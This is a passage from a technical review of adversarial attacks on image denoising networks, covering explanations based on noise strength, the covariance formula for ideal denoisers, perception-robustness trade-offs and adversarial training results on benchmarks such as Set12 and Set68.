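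25 / √(2 × 2,500) ≈ 0.35

Nearly all samples have a noise strength between 24 and 26. A push of 3 along the noise raises the strength to 28, more than eight standard deviations above average. Training will never produce such a sample by chance. A push of 3 in a random direction raises the strength to about 25.2, only half a standard deviation above average.

The patch size does not change the conclusion much. DnCNN has 17 layers of 3 × 3 filters, so each output pixel depends on a 35 × 35 window of input pixels. In a window of that size, the standard deviation is 0.5, and 28 is still six standard deviations from the average.

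A per-pixel budget of 3 grey levels makes the shift slightly smaller. To reach a strength of 28, an attacker would have to enlarge every noise value by 12 per cent, which would exceed the budget at about a third of the pixels. Ning and colleagues prove that, under a per-pixel budget, an attacker lengthens the noise most by changing every pixel by the full amount in the direction of its existing noise. With a budget of 3, this gives a strength of about 27.5.

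In their account, a denoiser trains only on samples from the shell and therefore fails on perturbed noise outside it. Networks trained on the same kind of noise share this gap in training, whatever their design, so perturbations carry over from one to another.

The theorems prove how far a perturbation can move the noise from the shell, but not what a network does there. The absence of such noise from training also cannot explain the failure by itself. A push of 3 in the direction opposite to the noise gives a strength of 22, which is as far from the shell as 28, yet it does no harm. The failure depends on the noise being stronger than the network's training prepared it to remove.

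### Training on slightly stronger noise

If unfamiliar strength causes the damage, training on slightly stronger noise should reduce it. Ning and colleagues tried this in two ways.

The paper's own method, typical set sampling (TS), draws several noise samples and keeps the one with the lowest probability density, which for Gaussian noise is the strongest. It then mixes the selected samples with ordinary ones. The lighter version, TS-Pres, uses two ordinary samples for each selected one, and TS-Def uses equal numbers.

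The simpler alternative is to train on two noise strengths together, 25 and either 25.5 or 26. The table compares results for DnCNN on Set12 images attacked with a per-pixel budget of 3.

| Training noise | Gaussian noise (dB) | Attacked images (dB) | Loss (dB) | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 only | 30.39 | 29.51 | 0.88 | |
| 25 and 25.5 | 30.40 | 29.82 | 0.58 | 34% |
| 25 and 26 | 30.38 | 30.02 | 0.36 | 59% |
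| TS-Pres | 30.39 | 30.02 | 0.37 | 57% |
| TS-Def | 30.35 | 30.19 | 0.16 | 82% |

Training on noise strengths 25 and 26 together removed about 60 per cent of the loss, with almost no drop in performance on ordinary noise. It matched TS-Pres, but needed about 200 passes through the training data instead of 100. The match is expected, because selecting the strongest sample is another way to train on slightly stronger noise. For a 50 × 50 patch, even the strongest of a thousand samples would typically have a strength of only about 26.1.

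The results for other networks vary more. TS-Pres removed about 70 per cent of DeamNet's loss, but only about a quarter of CTNet's and 14 per cent of DnCNN-B's. The small benefit for DnCNN-B makes sense because a blind network already trains on much stronger noise, but this does not explain CTNet's result.

These figures probably overstate the protection, because Ning and colleagues do not appear to have run new attacks on the retrained networks. They describe the attacked images as made for DnCNN models and test all the networks on them. DnCNN-B loses only 0.9 dB on these images, compared with 4 dB or more under a direct attack, so the perturbations cannot have been computed against DnCNN-B itself. The retrained networks resist perturbations that work on an ordinary DnCNN, but a new attack on a retrained network might find others that succeed.

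### How strong was the attacked noise?

One of Ning and colleagues' own experiments seems to contradict the typical-set explanation. In the control described earlier, plain Gaussian noise as strong as the attacked noise did not harm DnCNN. If the attacked noise had a strength of 27.5, the control would show that stronger noise is harmless, and the explanation would fail.

The outcome depends on how the control noise was matched to the attacked noise. The 2023 paper gives the control one paragraph, without PSNR figures, and describes the two only as having the same noise level. If this means the nominal level of 25, the control noise may have been weaker than the attacked noise, and the experiment does not show the effect of stronger noise.

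The retraining results can be used to estimate the strength of the attacked noise. Stronger noise lowers the output quality of every denoiser, even one trained for exactly that strength, because more of the picture is lost. On Set12, Zhang and colleagues report 30.43 dB for a DnCNN trained and tested at strength 25, and 28.82 dB for one trained and tested at 35. Interpolating gives a loss of about 0.45 dB from strength 25 to 27.5. If the attack had raised the noise to 27.5, retraining on Gaussian noise should not have reduced the loss much below 0.45 dB.

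TS-Def training greatly reduced the losses under attack, to 0.16 dB for DnCNN and 0.08 dB for DeamNet. DeamNet scored 30.57 dB on the attacked images, 0.13 dB below its best score on plain noise under any of the training methods. By the same interpolation, that drop corresponds to a noise strength of about 25.7. A perturbation of size 3 that gives this total lies at about 80° to the noise, which is nearly perpendicular.

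This estimate assumes that DeamNet's accuracy falls with noise strength at the same rate as DnCNN's, and that the attack strengthened the noise evenly across the image. The total could be higher if the perturbation followed the noise mainly in smooth areas, where a well-adapted denoiser can remove extra noise while losing little accuracy. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with perturbations that run mostly along the noise. It also fits poorly with an arc that ends 60° from the noise, because the computed perturbation would then fall outside the harmful region. The angle labels in the 2023 paper may therefore contain an error that the formula alone does not resolve.

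Ning and colleagues ran BM3D on two pictures with perturbations computed on DnCNN, and it lost only 0.06 and 0.22 dB. According to Zhang and colleagues, BM3D is about as sensitive as DnCNN to noise stronger than the level it is set for. If the noise in this test again had a nominal strength of 25 and the perturbations had raised it to 27.5, BM3D should have lost at least 0.4 dB on average. The comparison is rough because it uses only two pictures, but it agrees with the estimate from retraining.

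These results suggest that stronger noise harms non-blind networks, but that the computed perturbations cause most of their damage in some other way. Training on stronger noise can still help. A network trained at exactly 25 learns to remove noise of that strength and no more, so a small excess may remain in the output. Training at 26 as well may lead it to suppress noise-like patterns more firmly, including those that barely change the total strength. A direct test would be to measure the strength of the attacked noise and run the same DnCNN on plain Gaussian noise of that strength.

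The BM3D test is much weaker evidence that classical methods are robust, because it used no perturbations computed on BM3D itself. Perturbations computed on one method often do less damage to another, and DnCNN-B would look fairly safe if tested only with perturbations computed on DnCNN. Attacking BM3D directly is harder because its choice of similar blocks changes abruptly and gives no useful gradient. An attack such as SPSA could get around this, since it only needs to run the denoiser.

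The same gap affects a defence that Ning and colleagues added to their 2023 paper when it appeared in *Neurocomputing* in July 2026. The defence combines classical and learned denoisers. Whether it works depends on how well the combination resists perturbations computed specifically against it.

### A separate weakness in blind networks

Transfer results from blind networks do not support the claim, repeated in the journal version, that blind, non-blind, plug-and-play and unfolding denoisers share almost the same set of harmful inputs. Perturbations computed on DnCNN-B degrade its own output by about 4 dB but hardly affect non-blind networks. Attacks transfer reasonably well from DnCNN to DnCNN-B but very poorly in the other direction. DnCNN-B seems to share the modest weakness of the other networks and to have a larger one of its own.

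Noise outside the training range cannot be the cause. The original DnCNN-B trains on every strength from 0 to 55, so noise of strength 28 is within its range. Yan and colleagues also kept the combined noise within their network's training range, yet an attack with a budget of 7 still reduced its performance by 6.5 dB at noise level 15. The typical-set theory concerns only the length of the noise, and a blind network trains on a range of lengths.

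A more promising hypothesis is that the perturbation distorts the network's implicit estimate of the noise strength. The network would leave noise behind if the estimate were too low, and remove real detail if it were too high.

The best possible blind denoiser does depend on such an estimate. Kadkhodaie, Pooladian and colleagues (2026), in *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality*, derive its output, which can be written as

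f(y) = ∫ f_σ(y) dΠ(σ | y)

Here f_σ(y) is the posterior mean for a known noise strength σ, and Π(σ | y) is the probability of each strength given the noisy image y. The ideal blind denoiser averages the outputs of the ideal non-blind denoisers, weighting each by Π(σ | y).

The strength of random noise, σ, can usually be estimated very precisely from the noisy image. In a synthetic example, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used clean signals that vary in only two dimensions. The estimates of σ were widely scattered when the noisy signal also had two dimensions, but clustered tightly around the true value when it had many more. Clean signals with few degrees of freedom leave most dimensions empty, so anything that appears in them must be noise.

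*The Geometry of Noise* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case. If clean images lie in a flat subspace of dimension d within a space of D dimensions, the estimate settles at

σ̂ = r / √(D − d)

where r is the distance from the noisy image to the subspace. *A statistical theory for blind denoising* (2026) takes up the question of when else a single noisy sample is enough to estimate the strength.

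These results concern random noise, but the formula also shows that an attacker could move an ideal estimate only slightly. A perturbation with a root-mean-square size of 3 changes r by at most 3√D, so when d is much smaller than D, it can move an estimate of 25 only to between about 22 and 28. The resulting error is smaller than this shift, because a perturbation that shortens r also removes actual noise from the image. To create a large mismatch between the estimate and the actual noise level, the attacker has to put noise inside the subspace, where it looks like part of the picture.

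So if misjudged strength explains a loss of 4 dB, the network's estimate of noise strength must be much more fragile than the ideal one. This is possible because ordinary training doesn't force a network to use the length of the whole noise vector. It could rely on a few local cues, such as the fine grain in smooth areas, which a small perturbation might change. Yan and colleagues' test with uniform noise shows only that any such cues still work when the independent noise values follow a different distribution.

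The hypothesis can be tested by measuring how much a blind denoiser removes, ‖y − f(y)‖ / √D. This quantity is an estimate of the noise strength, and Kadkhodaie and colleagues use it as one when generating images. If an attack makes DnCNN-B underestimate the noise, the estimate should fall well below the true strength. If the estimate stays close to the true strength while the output gets worse, the network is removing the right amount of noise in the wrong pattern, which PSNR cannot distinguish from the first case.

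### Networks without additive constants

Experiments with random noise show that the way DnCNN handles noise strength can indeed be fragile. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, trained denoisers on limited ranges of strength and tested them beyond those ranges. Near any given input, a network of this kind acts as a linear filter plus a constant:

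f(y) = A_y y + b_y

The matrix A_y contains the filter weights, and b_y is the net bias, the combined effect of the constants that each layer adds. The net bias was small within the training range but grew very rapidly just beyond it, where the network removed much less noise than was present.

Mohan and colleagues then removed every additive constant from the network. DnCNN's layers combine filters with an operation that sets negative values to zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number α does not change which values are negative, so without constants the whole network satisfies

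f(αy) = αf(y)

This lets the network handle noise strengths it never trained on. Dividing a picture with noise of strength 90 by nine gives a low-contrast picture with noise of strength 10, so a network that can clean the low-contrast picture can also clean the original. In one example, an ordinary DnCNN and a version without constants both trained on noise from 0 to 10. At strength 90, the ordinary DnCNN failed, while the version without constants performed about as well as the best denoisers. Removing the constants also worked for three other network designs.

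Transformers also work best at the noise strength they were trained on. Saied and Fleuret (2026), in *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising*, trained DnCNN and the transformer SwinIR at a single strength and found that both did worse at other strengths. Their remedy leaves the network unchanged but adds a wrapper, which subtracts the image's average brightness, divides by the standard deviation of its pixels, runs the network and reverses both steps on the output. As a result, the output scales with the input's contrast and shifts with its brightness. The wrapper lowered DnCNN's performance at the training strength by only 0.07 dB on Set12 at σ = 25, and it made both networks much more stable at other strengths.

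Two very different designs thus learn the same dependence on the noise strength used in training. This supports the part of Ning and colleagues' explanation that concerns stronger noise and gives one reason why some perturbations carry over from DnCNN to SwinIR.

The scaling property does not protect against computed perturbations in general. It determines only how the output changes when the whole image is multiplied by a constant, which is one direction among tens of thousands, and the local gain in the others can still be high. Mohan and colleagues tested their networks on random noise, not on attacks, but their design could help separate the two possible weaknesses. If a DnCNN without additive constants, trained at a single noise strength, lost much less than an ordinary one under the same direct attack, unfamiliar noise strength would be a major cause of the loss. If a blind version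 still lost about 4 dB, the cause would have to be the arrangement of the perturbation across the image.

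## What the mathematics says about sensitivity in good denoisers

All the networks in these attacks approximate the posterior mean, so some of their weakness may come from the posterior mean itself. For Gaussian noise, an exact formula gives the sensitivity of the posterior mean at every input. The formula implies that even a perfect denoiser amplifies some small perturbations, and it shows at which inputs this happens.

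### The covariance formula

Near a noisy image y, a small perturbation δ changes the output of a smooth denoiser by about J(y)δ. The matrix J(y), called the Jacobian, contains the derivative of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. For the ideal denoiser,

J(y) = Cov(x | y) / σ²

where Cov(x | y) is the posterior covariance. It describes how widely the clean images that remain possible given y spread around their average, and in which patterns they differ.

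The proof is short. The posterior mean weights each clean image x by its prior probability times exp(−‖y − x‖² / 2σ²). Moving y by a small δ multiplies that weight by about 1 + (x − y)·δ / σ². The weights must still add up to one, and after this correction the factor is

1 + (x − f(y))·δ / σ²

The perturbation δ gives more weight to clean images on the side of the current output f(y) that it points toward, and less to those on the other side. The average therefore moves by the mean of x [(x − f(y))·δ] / σ², which equals Cov(x | y) δ / σ².

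Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, credit the formula to Hatsell and Nolte and derive it from a more general identity. It also follows from an older result, usually called Tweedie's formula:

f(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y)

Robbins published Tweedie's formula for single numbers and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, while other authors cite a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. Differentiating the formula gives J(y) = I + σ² ∇² log p(y), where I is the identity matrix and p is the probability density of noisy images. The gain exceeds 1 wherever log p curves upward in some direction, as it does in a valley between two peaks.

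The covariance formula implies that J is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector of J is a pattern that J only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The largest gain at y is therefore the largest eigenvalue. The ideal denoiser amplifies some perturbation exactly when the clean image, given y, has a standard deviation greater than σ along some pattern.

Averaged over noisy images, the variance along a fixed pattern cannot exceed σ², because returning y unchanged already achieves that error. At a particular y, the variance can be much larger.

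The expected squared error at y, summed over all pixels, is σ² times the sum of the eigenvalues. If DnCNN-B's usual error of 5.9 at noise strength 15 were the best possible, the eigenvalues would average (5.9 / 15)², or about 0.15. With that average, some eigenvalues could still be well above 1.

### A clean value with two possibilities

Suppose a single pixel has a clean value of either +50 or −50, measured from mid-grey, with equal probability. The noise strength is 25. Dytso and colleagues give the ideal denoiser for values of +1 and −1, and rescaling their formula gives

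f(y) = 50 tanh(50y / 625)

| Noisy value y | Output | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 48.2 | 13.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 37.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 46.2 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 4 |

At y = 0 the two clean values are equally likely, so the posterior variance is 50² = 2,500. Dividing by the noise variance of 625 gives a gain of 4. Increasing y from 0 to 5 moves the output from 0 to 19.

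Wolf and colleagues prove in *Physics Matters in PnP* that the gain of the ideal denoiser is at most M²/σ² if no clean image has a length greater than M. In the example, M is 50, so the limit is 4, and the denoiser reaches it. For photographs, the limit is too loose to be useful. A 256 × 256 picture measured from mid-grey can have a length of 127.5 × 256 = 32,640, so the limit at σ = 25 is 1.7 million.

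The limit rises as the noise gets weaker, but inputs near the tipping point become rarer. At σ = 10, the two-value denoiser has a peak gain of 25, but y falls within 5 of zero only about three times in a million. At σ = 25, y falls in that range 2.2 per cent of the time, and the gain is above 1 for about 9 per cent of inputs.

A denoiser's average error doesn't show whether it is especially sensitive at some inputs. The two-value denoiser has a root-mean-square error of about 13.1, and inputs within 5 of zero contribute roughly 30 per cent of the squared error. The denoiser for a different signal can have the same average error and no sensitive inputs.

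### Why a Gaussian signal has no tipping point

If the clean value follows a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, the ideal denoiser multiplies y, measured from the mean, by

s² / (s² + σ²)

This gain is below 1 and is the same at every input. With s = 15.4 and σ = 25, it is 0.27, and the root-mean-square error is again 13.1. The two problems are equally hard on average, but the maximum gain is 0.27 here and 4 in the earlier one.

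For whole images with a Gaussian prior, the ideal denoiser is a fixed matrix. The same fraction applies along each pattern, where s² is now the variance of clean images along that pattern.

The gain also stays at or below 1 for any prior whose log density is concave (never curves upward). Adding Gaussian noise preserves concavity, so the second-derivative term in J(y) = I + σ² ∇² log p(y) cannot raise the gain above 1. Amplification requires a prior with distinct alternatives, such as an edge that is either present or absent.

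### An attack on a perfect denoiser

A single pixel's noisy value y is rarely near the tipping point, but a picture gives an attacker thousands of chances to find one that is. One example is a picture of random dots, in which every pixel is independently +50 or −50 before noise of strength 25 is added. The ideal denoiser applies the tanh formula to each pixel separately.

An attacker limited to a root-mean-square change of 5 can concentrate it on 4 per cent of the pixels, changing each by 25. The best targets are pixels that the noise has brought almost to zero but left on the correct side of it, and the attack moves these well onto the wrong side.

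The error then rises from 13.1 to about 22 grey levels, a loss of 4.6 dB, and the gain is about 2.7. The attack also raises the total noise strength from 25 to about 27, but random noise of that strength would raise the denoiser's error to only about 16.

This denoiser has the lowest possible error on random noise, so any change that protects it from attack must raise that error. But random dots are an extreme case because, unlike in a photograph, a pixel's neighbours carry no information about it. In a photograph, the ambiguity is about whole features rather than single pixels.

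### A possible source of false contours

The two-value example also applies to deciding whether a clear sky contains a faint line. Suppose the line would cover 100 pixels and be 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. The pictures with and without it differ by a vector of length 10 × √100 = 100, so each is 50 from their midpoint. If the two pictures are equally likely and the noise strength is 25, deciding between them is exactly the two-value problem.

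A push of 5 along this pattern changes each of the 100 pixels by half a grey level. At the tipping point, the same push changes the line's brightness in the output by 1.9 grey levels.

Real skies are usually empty, which moves the tipping point without lowering the peak gain. If an empty sky is a thousand times more likely than one with the line, the tipping point moves from 0 to about 43, and the gain there is still 4. An attacker would have to supply more evidence for the line, but even drawing the whole line into a 256 × 256 picture uses a root-mean-square budget of only 0.39 grey levels. A budget of 3 would allow 59 such lines.

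An ideal denoiser would therefore also produce false contours if an attacker hid enough evidence for them in the noise. This may explain the contours in Yan and colleagues' attacked pictures, but nobody has tested that directly.

Evidence from trained networks gives it some support. In *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, Manor and Michaeli looked for the patterns to which a denoiser is most sensitive. They added a small pattern to the noisy image, ran the network, subtracted its normal output, and used the rescaled difference as the next pattern. Each repetition multiplies the pattern by J, until only the patterns that the denoiser is most sensitive to remain.

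For the transformer SwinIR, these patterns included cracks on an old vase and the stripes of a tiger. For a face denoiser at noise strength 122, they changed the colour of a moustache or how far a mouth was open. For a noisy handwritten digit, one pattern turned a 4 into a 9. The estimated posterior had a peak at each digit, and the network's output lay between the two peaks, where the probability was lower.

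The formula predicts these kinds of ambiguity. But Manor and Michaeli inferred the posterior from the network's own derivatives, so the patterns reflect real ambiguity only to the extent that the network behaves like the ideal denoiser.

Comparing a perturbation with the change it causes in the output would test the inference. Because the ideal J is symmetric, the most efficient small perturbation for producing a contour looks like the contour itself. Wolf and colleagues also prove that the ideal denoiser is monotone, which means that

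(f(y + δ) − f(y)) · δ ≥ 0

for a perturbation of any size. If a false contour came from a perturbation that bore no resemblance to it, the network would be a more likely cause than the ambiguity of the picture. A negative product would prove that the network departs from the ideal.

### Natural-looking output and the Lipschitz constant

Many restoration networks are designed to produce sharp images that look like real photographs instead of the blurred averages that minimise squared error, and this makes them more sensitive to changes in their input.

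In the two-value example, a natural-looking denoiser would output only +50 or −50, depending on the sign of y. Its root-mean-square error would be 15.1, not much worse than 13.1. But its output would jump by 100 at y = 0, so it would have an infinite Lipschitz constant.

Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*. It applies to any deterministic restorer, in any task where the input does not determine the clean image exactly, including denoising. The theorem compares the joint distribution of clean and degraded images with that of restored and degraded images. The two match only if the restored images look natural and fit the data.

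Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Then the Lipschitz constant satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ m₁ / √W − m₂

for positive constants m₁ and m₂ that depend on the task. As W approaches zero, the Lipschitz constant must grow without limit.

The proof starts from inputs y that have two groups of plausible clean images at least a distance β apart. If W is small, there must be two inputs close to y whose outputs are near different groups. These inputs are at most c√W apart, for some constant c, while their outputs are at least β − c√W apart. Dividing the output distance by the input distance gives a gain of at least β / (c√W) − 1.

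Ohayon and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a one-dimensional denoiser. The clean value and the noise are both standard Gaussian, so the posterior mean for a noisy value y is y/2, which has a gain of one half everywhere. The pairs (y/2, y) lie on a straight line, whereas real pairs of clean and noisy values form a cloud around it. A single-valued function can approximate the cloud only by swinging up and down rapidly as y changes.

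They trained small networks to do this, and trained a second network to distinguish the denoiser's pairs from real ones. They also penalized changes in the output when a little noise was added to y. As they weakened the penalty, the pairs became more realistic and the average gain rose.

They also tested 14 networks that enlarge photographs by a factor of four, using 100 images and three ways of producing the small versions. Their attack changed each input pixel by at most one grey level. Networks whose output was more realistic and consistent with the input generally had a higher average gain.

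This is a correlation among networks that differ in several ways, and the main plots omit the networks far from the trend. These exceptions do not contradict the theorem, because it sets only a minimum sensitivity, and a network with unrealistic output can still be fragile.

In a further experiment, Ohayon and colleagues used this sensitivity to change the apparent gender of some restored faces. They reduced 1,000 photographs of faces to 32 × 32 pixels, added noise of strength 10, and restored them with GFPGAN, which is designed to produce realistic faces. They then perturbed the inputs so that a classifier would label the restored faces as female. A different classifier labelled 63.3 per cent of the restored faces as female before the attack and 72.2 per cent after it. Some of the faces gained make-up or jewellery.

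For comparison, they trained a network called RRDB on the same data, using only the average absolute pixel error. Its output was blurrier, and the attack failed. The share classified as female fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent. The two networks also differ in design, so the training objective may not account for the whole difference.

The theorem has little bearing on denoisers like DnCNN. A network trained only for squared error outputs averages rather than reproducing the distribution of real images, so W stays well above zero and the lower bound may even be negative. In the one-dimensional example, the best denoiser for squared error has a gain of only one half. The theorem applies more directly to generative restorers.

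Ohayon and colleagues distinguish their result from an older trade-off between stability and accuracy. The older trade-off arises because a method that accurately recovers two different images from almost identical measurements has, by definition, a high gain. It should be milder in denoising, where noise obscures patterns without removing them, than in tasks whose measurements lose some patterns altogether.

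### Guarantees that hold only on average

There are also positive results about noise, but they concern random noise. Lerma Pineda and Petersen (2022), in *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems*, consider noiseless measurements that lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a space of D dimensions. They prove that a network exists which recovers the underlying signal accurately and responds to weak Gaussian noise η with an average squared change of order

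(d / D) × E‖η‖²

Training on randomly perturbed data can produce a network with this property. If d is one hundredth of D, the network reduces random noise to about a tenth of its size, ignoring constants.

The reduction occurs because only a small part of random noise falls along the surface. A computed perturbation can lie entirely along the surface, where it looks like a change in the signal. An accurate denoiser must pass on such changes almost unaltered, or it would also damage the signal. The same network can therefore have a gain of 0.1 for random noise and about 1 for the worst perturbation, even if nothing went wrong in training.

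Yan and colleagues' DnCNN-B shows a similar but smaller contrast between random noise and attacks. A denoiser that only passed on signal-like changes would have a gain near 1. Some of DnCNN-B's gains under attack were higher, which can happen only if the pictures are ambiguous or the network differs from the ideal denoiser.

### How the derivatives of trained networks differ from the ideal

Training penalizes errors in a denoiser's output but does not directly constrain its derivatives. In *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) checked whether a denoiser from an image generator had the symmetric Jacobian that the formula requires. On photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, the Jacobian was clearly asymmetric. Its symmetric part also had negative eigenvalues, so pushing the input along certain patterns moved the output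 the opposite way along the same patterns, which cannot happen with an ideal denoiser.

Photographs have no known ideal denoiser to compare with, so Hen and colleagues also built an artificial problem that has one. The clean signals had 256 dimensions and came from a mixture of eight Gaussians, for which the ideal denoiser, the posterior mean, has an exact formula. They trained a small network on samples and computed the full Jacobian of both the network and the exact denoiser. Only the network showed the same two defects.

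The defects mattered when Hen and colleagues used the Jacobian to guide the reconstruction of incomplete signals. The method that relied on the Jacobian directly worked best with the exact denoiser but became much less accurate with the trained one.

Other networks may come closer to the ideal. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues, 2023) treats a network's Jacobian as approximately symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, citing measurements by Mohan and colleagues. It describes denoising as shrinkage in a set of patterns that adapts to each picture, where the network keeps patterns with large eigenvalues and suppresses those with small ones.

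A large eigenvalue can be a sign of quality. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) compared three image generators trained on ImageNet. The models that generated better images had denoiser Jacobians with larger leading eigenvalues, but their denoising errors were too similar to distinguish the models. Graikos and colleagues suggest that the smallest model gives similar outputs for all inputs near a given noisy image, while the better ones respond to small differences between those inputs.

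They then retrained the smallest model to change the eigenvalues. They measured the results with FID, a score for generated images where lower is better.

| Training of the smallest model | Effect on the ten largest eigenvalues | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 59.8 |
| With mild random perturbations | almost none | 56.1 |
| With perturbations that strengthen the leading patterns | increase | 54.4 |
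| With both | increase | 52.4 |

Mild random perturbations left the most sensitive patterns as sensitive as before. Stronger perturbations reduced some leading eigenvalues but made the generated images worse. These models work on a compressed representation of the picture, and the study did not test any attacks. Still, the results suggest that reducing every gain would remove sensitivity that a good denoiser needs.

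### Three sources of fragility

A high gain can come from the ideal denoiser, from imperfect learning, or from inputs that training never covered.

More training cannot remove the ideal denoiser's own sensitivity to ambiguous pictures without increasing the average error.

A network that has learned imperfectly differs from the ideal denoiser on ordinary noisy images. The difference can be small in the output but large in the derivatives. For example, a ripple in the output with an amplitude of one grey level that repeats every two grey levels of input barely affects the average error, but its slope reaches about 3.

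Such a ripple can shift the output by at most two grey levels, however large the perturbation, so the size of the learning error limits the ripple's effect. The network's mean squared error equals the ideal denoiser's plus the mean squared difference between their outputs. If the ideal denoiser were 0.5 dB better than DnCNN-B at noise strength 15, the two outputs would typically differ by about 2 grey levels. Between one ordinary input and another, this difference could then add about 4 grey levels to the change in the ideal denoiser's output.

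Yan and colleagues' largest attack moved the output by at least 6.5. If the assumed 0.5 dB is about right, either the ideal denoiser's output would also move, or the attack produces inputs on which the network is much further from the ideal than usual.

The remaining source of fragility is inputs for which training does not constrain the denoiser's output. The output then depends on how the network's design and training lead it to extrapolate. Ning and colleagues' typical-set argument concerns one group of these inputs, those with unusually strong or weak noise.

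### Measurements that could tell them apart

Ordinary test images can put a limit on the ideal denoiser's share of the gain. No denoiser can have a smaller expected squared error along a pattern than the posterior variance along it. The test has four steps:

1. For each noisy image y, find the network's most sensitive pattern v, scaled to length 1, without using the clean image.
2. Measure the component of the network's error along it, (f(y) − x)·v.
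3. Average the square of this component over many images and divide by σ². The result is an upper limit on the ideal denoiser's average gain along these patterns.
4. Compare it with the network's own average gain along the same patterns.

The search must not use the clean image because it would then favour patterns along which the error happens to be large.

Suppose, for example, that the network's gain is 1.5 at σ = 25. The ideal denoiser could have the same gain only if the typical error along these patterns were at least 25 × √1.5, or about 31. If the measured error were only 15, the ideal denoiser's gain could be no more than 0.36, and most of the sensitivity would come from the network itself.

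To tell whether a denoiser fails because it learned imperfectly or because the inputs are unfamiliar, one has to compare its behavior on ordinary and attacked images. Hen and colleagues' artificial problem would allow a direct comparison, although they did not use it to study attacks. One could attack both the exact denoiser and the trained network, then measure how much their outputs differ from each other on ordinary inputs and on attacked ones. If they differ little on ordinary inputs and a lot on attacked ones, the network fails mainly on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

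For photographs, one could train several copies of a network from different random starting points. If the copies agree on ordinary noisy images but disagree on attacked ones, training does not determine the output on the attacked images. Agreement on attacked images would be harder to interpret, because networks of the same design may share an error.

The ideal blind and non-blind denoisers give almost the same output for ordinary noise, yet Ning and colleagues' direct attack lowered the performance of the blind DnCNN-B by 4.5 dB and that of the non-blind DnCNN by only 0.9 dB. Ambiguity in the pictures cannot easily explain this difference, because it affects both networks' task equally. Most of the blind network's loss therefore probably comes from what it learned or failed to learn.

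The cause of DnCNN's smaller loss is less clear. Perturbations made for DnCNN transfer to several other designs, which suggests that they exploit ambiguities affecting every good denoiser. They barely harmed BM3D, which is evidence against this explanation, although BM3D is less accurate and may respond less to subtle evidence. The ideal denoiser could also lose more than 0.9 dB, because a trained network can be smoother than the ideal and so less sensitive.

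## Retraining and redesigning denoisers to test the explanations

If a suspected cause does make denoisers vulnerable, removing it should make them less vulnerable. Several groups have changed how they train or build denoisers, mainly to make them safer, and their results also test the explanations.

As with the networks retrained on stronger noise, these results mean little unless the attacker computes new perturbations for the changed network. Ning and colleagues warn that some defences obscure the gradients an attack uses. Such a defence stops weak attacks, but the harmful perturbations still exist and a stronger attack can find them.

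### Hybrid adversarial training

In adversarial training, the training data include perturbations computed against the network as it learns. The version that Yan and colleagues developed, hybrid adversarial training (HAT), minimises the average of

½ [ ‖f(y) − x‖² / (1 + α) + α ‖f(y) − f(y + δ)‖² / (1 + α) ]

The first term is the ordinary error. The second measures how far the output moves when ObsAtk adds its perturbation δ to the noisy image y, so it penalises a high local gain.

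The weight α sets the balance between the two loss terms. At α = 0, only ordinary training remains. If α is very large, the network can minimize its loss by returning the same image for every input, because that output never changes. Yan and colleagues used α = 1 for their main tests, which weights the terms equally. Their training budget was 5 grey levels, so a gain of 1 would contribute a squared change of 25 per pixel. The ordinary squared error at noise level 15 is about 44, so the two terms are similar in size.

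To save time, they trained with a one-step attack, but they tested with the five-step ObsAtk, which computes its perturbations on the network under test. For comparison, they also trained networks on attacked images alone. The table gives DnCNN-B's average PSNR on Set68, in decibels.

| Training | Noise level | Gaussian noise | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 31.68 | 27.98 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
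| Attacked images only | 15 | 31.53 | 28.74 | 27.43 | 26.68 |
| HAT | 15 | 31.36 | 29.52 | 28.34 | 27.34 |
| Ordinary | 25 | 29.16 | 26.20 | 24.26 | 23.12 |
| Attacked images only | 25 | 29.05 | 27.02 | 25.51 | 24.34 |
| HAT | 25 | 28.88 | 27.48 | 26.40 | 25.32 |

At noise level 15 with an attack budget of 7, HAT raised the score under attack from 26.08 to 27.34 dB. The attack had lowered the ordinary network's score by 5.6 dB, so HAT recovered less than a quarter of the loss. With a budget of 3 it recovered about 42 per cent, and at noise level 25 it recovered between 36 and 44 per cent.

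HAT reduced denoising quality on Gaussian noise by about 0.3 dB. At noise level 15, the squared error per pixel rose from 44 to 48, while the error under the largest attack fell from 160 to 120. Much of the sensitivity that HAT removed therefore contributed little to the network's ordinary accuracy. This doesn't show where the sensitivity came from, because making an ideal denoiser less sensitive would also reduce its accuracy somewhat.

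The triangle inequality used earlier gives a lower bound on the retrained network's local gain. With a budget of 3, the bound falls from about 1.2 to 0.5 at both noise levels. The true gain could still be above 1, so HAT may have reduced the amplification without ending it.

Training a network for one known noise strength seems to protect it more than HAT does. On Set12 at noise level 25, the blind network trained with HAT scored 27.96 dB under an attack with a budget of 3. An ordinary non-blind DnCNN scored 29.47 dB on the same pictures under Ning and colleagues' attack, which had a per-pixel budget of 3. The attacks differ, but Ning and colleagues' attack did slightly more damage to an ordinary blind network, so a weaker attack does not explain the non-blind network's higher score.

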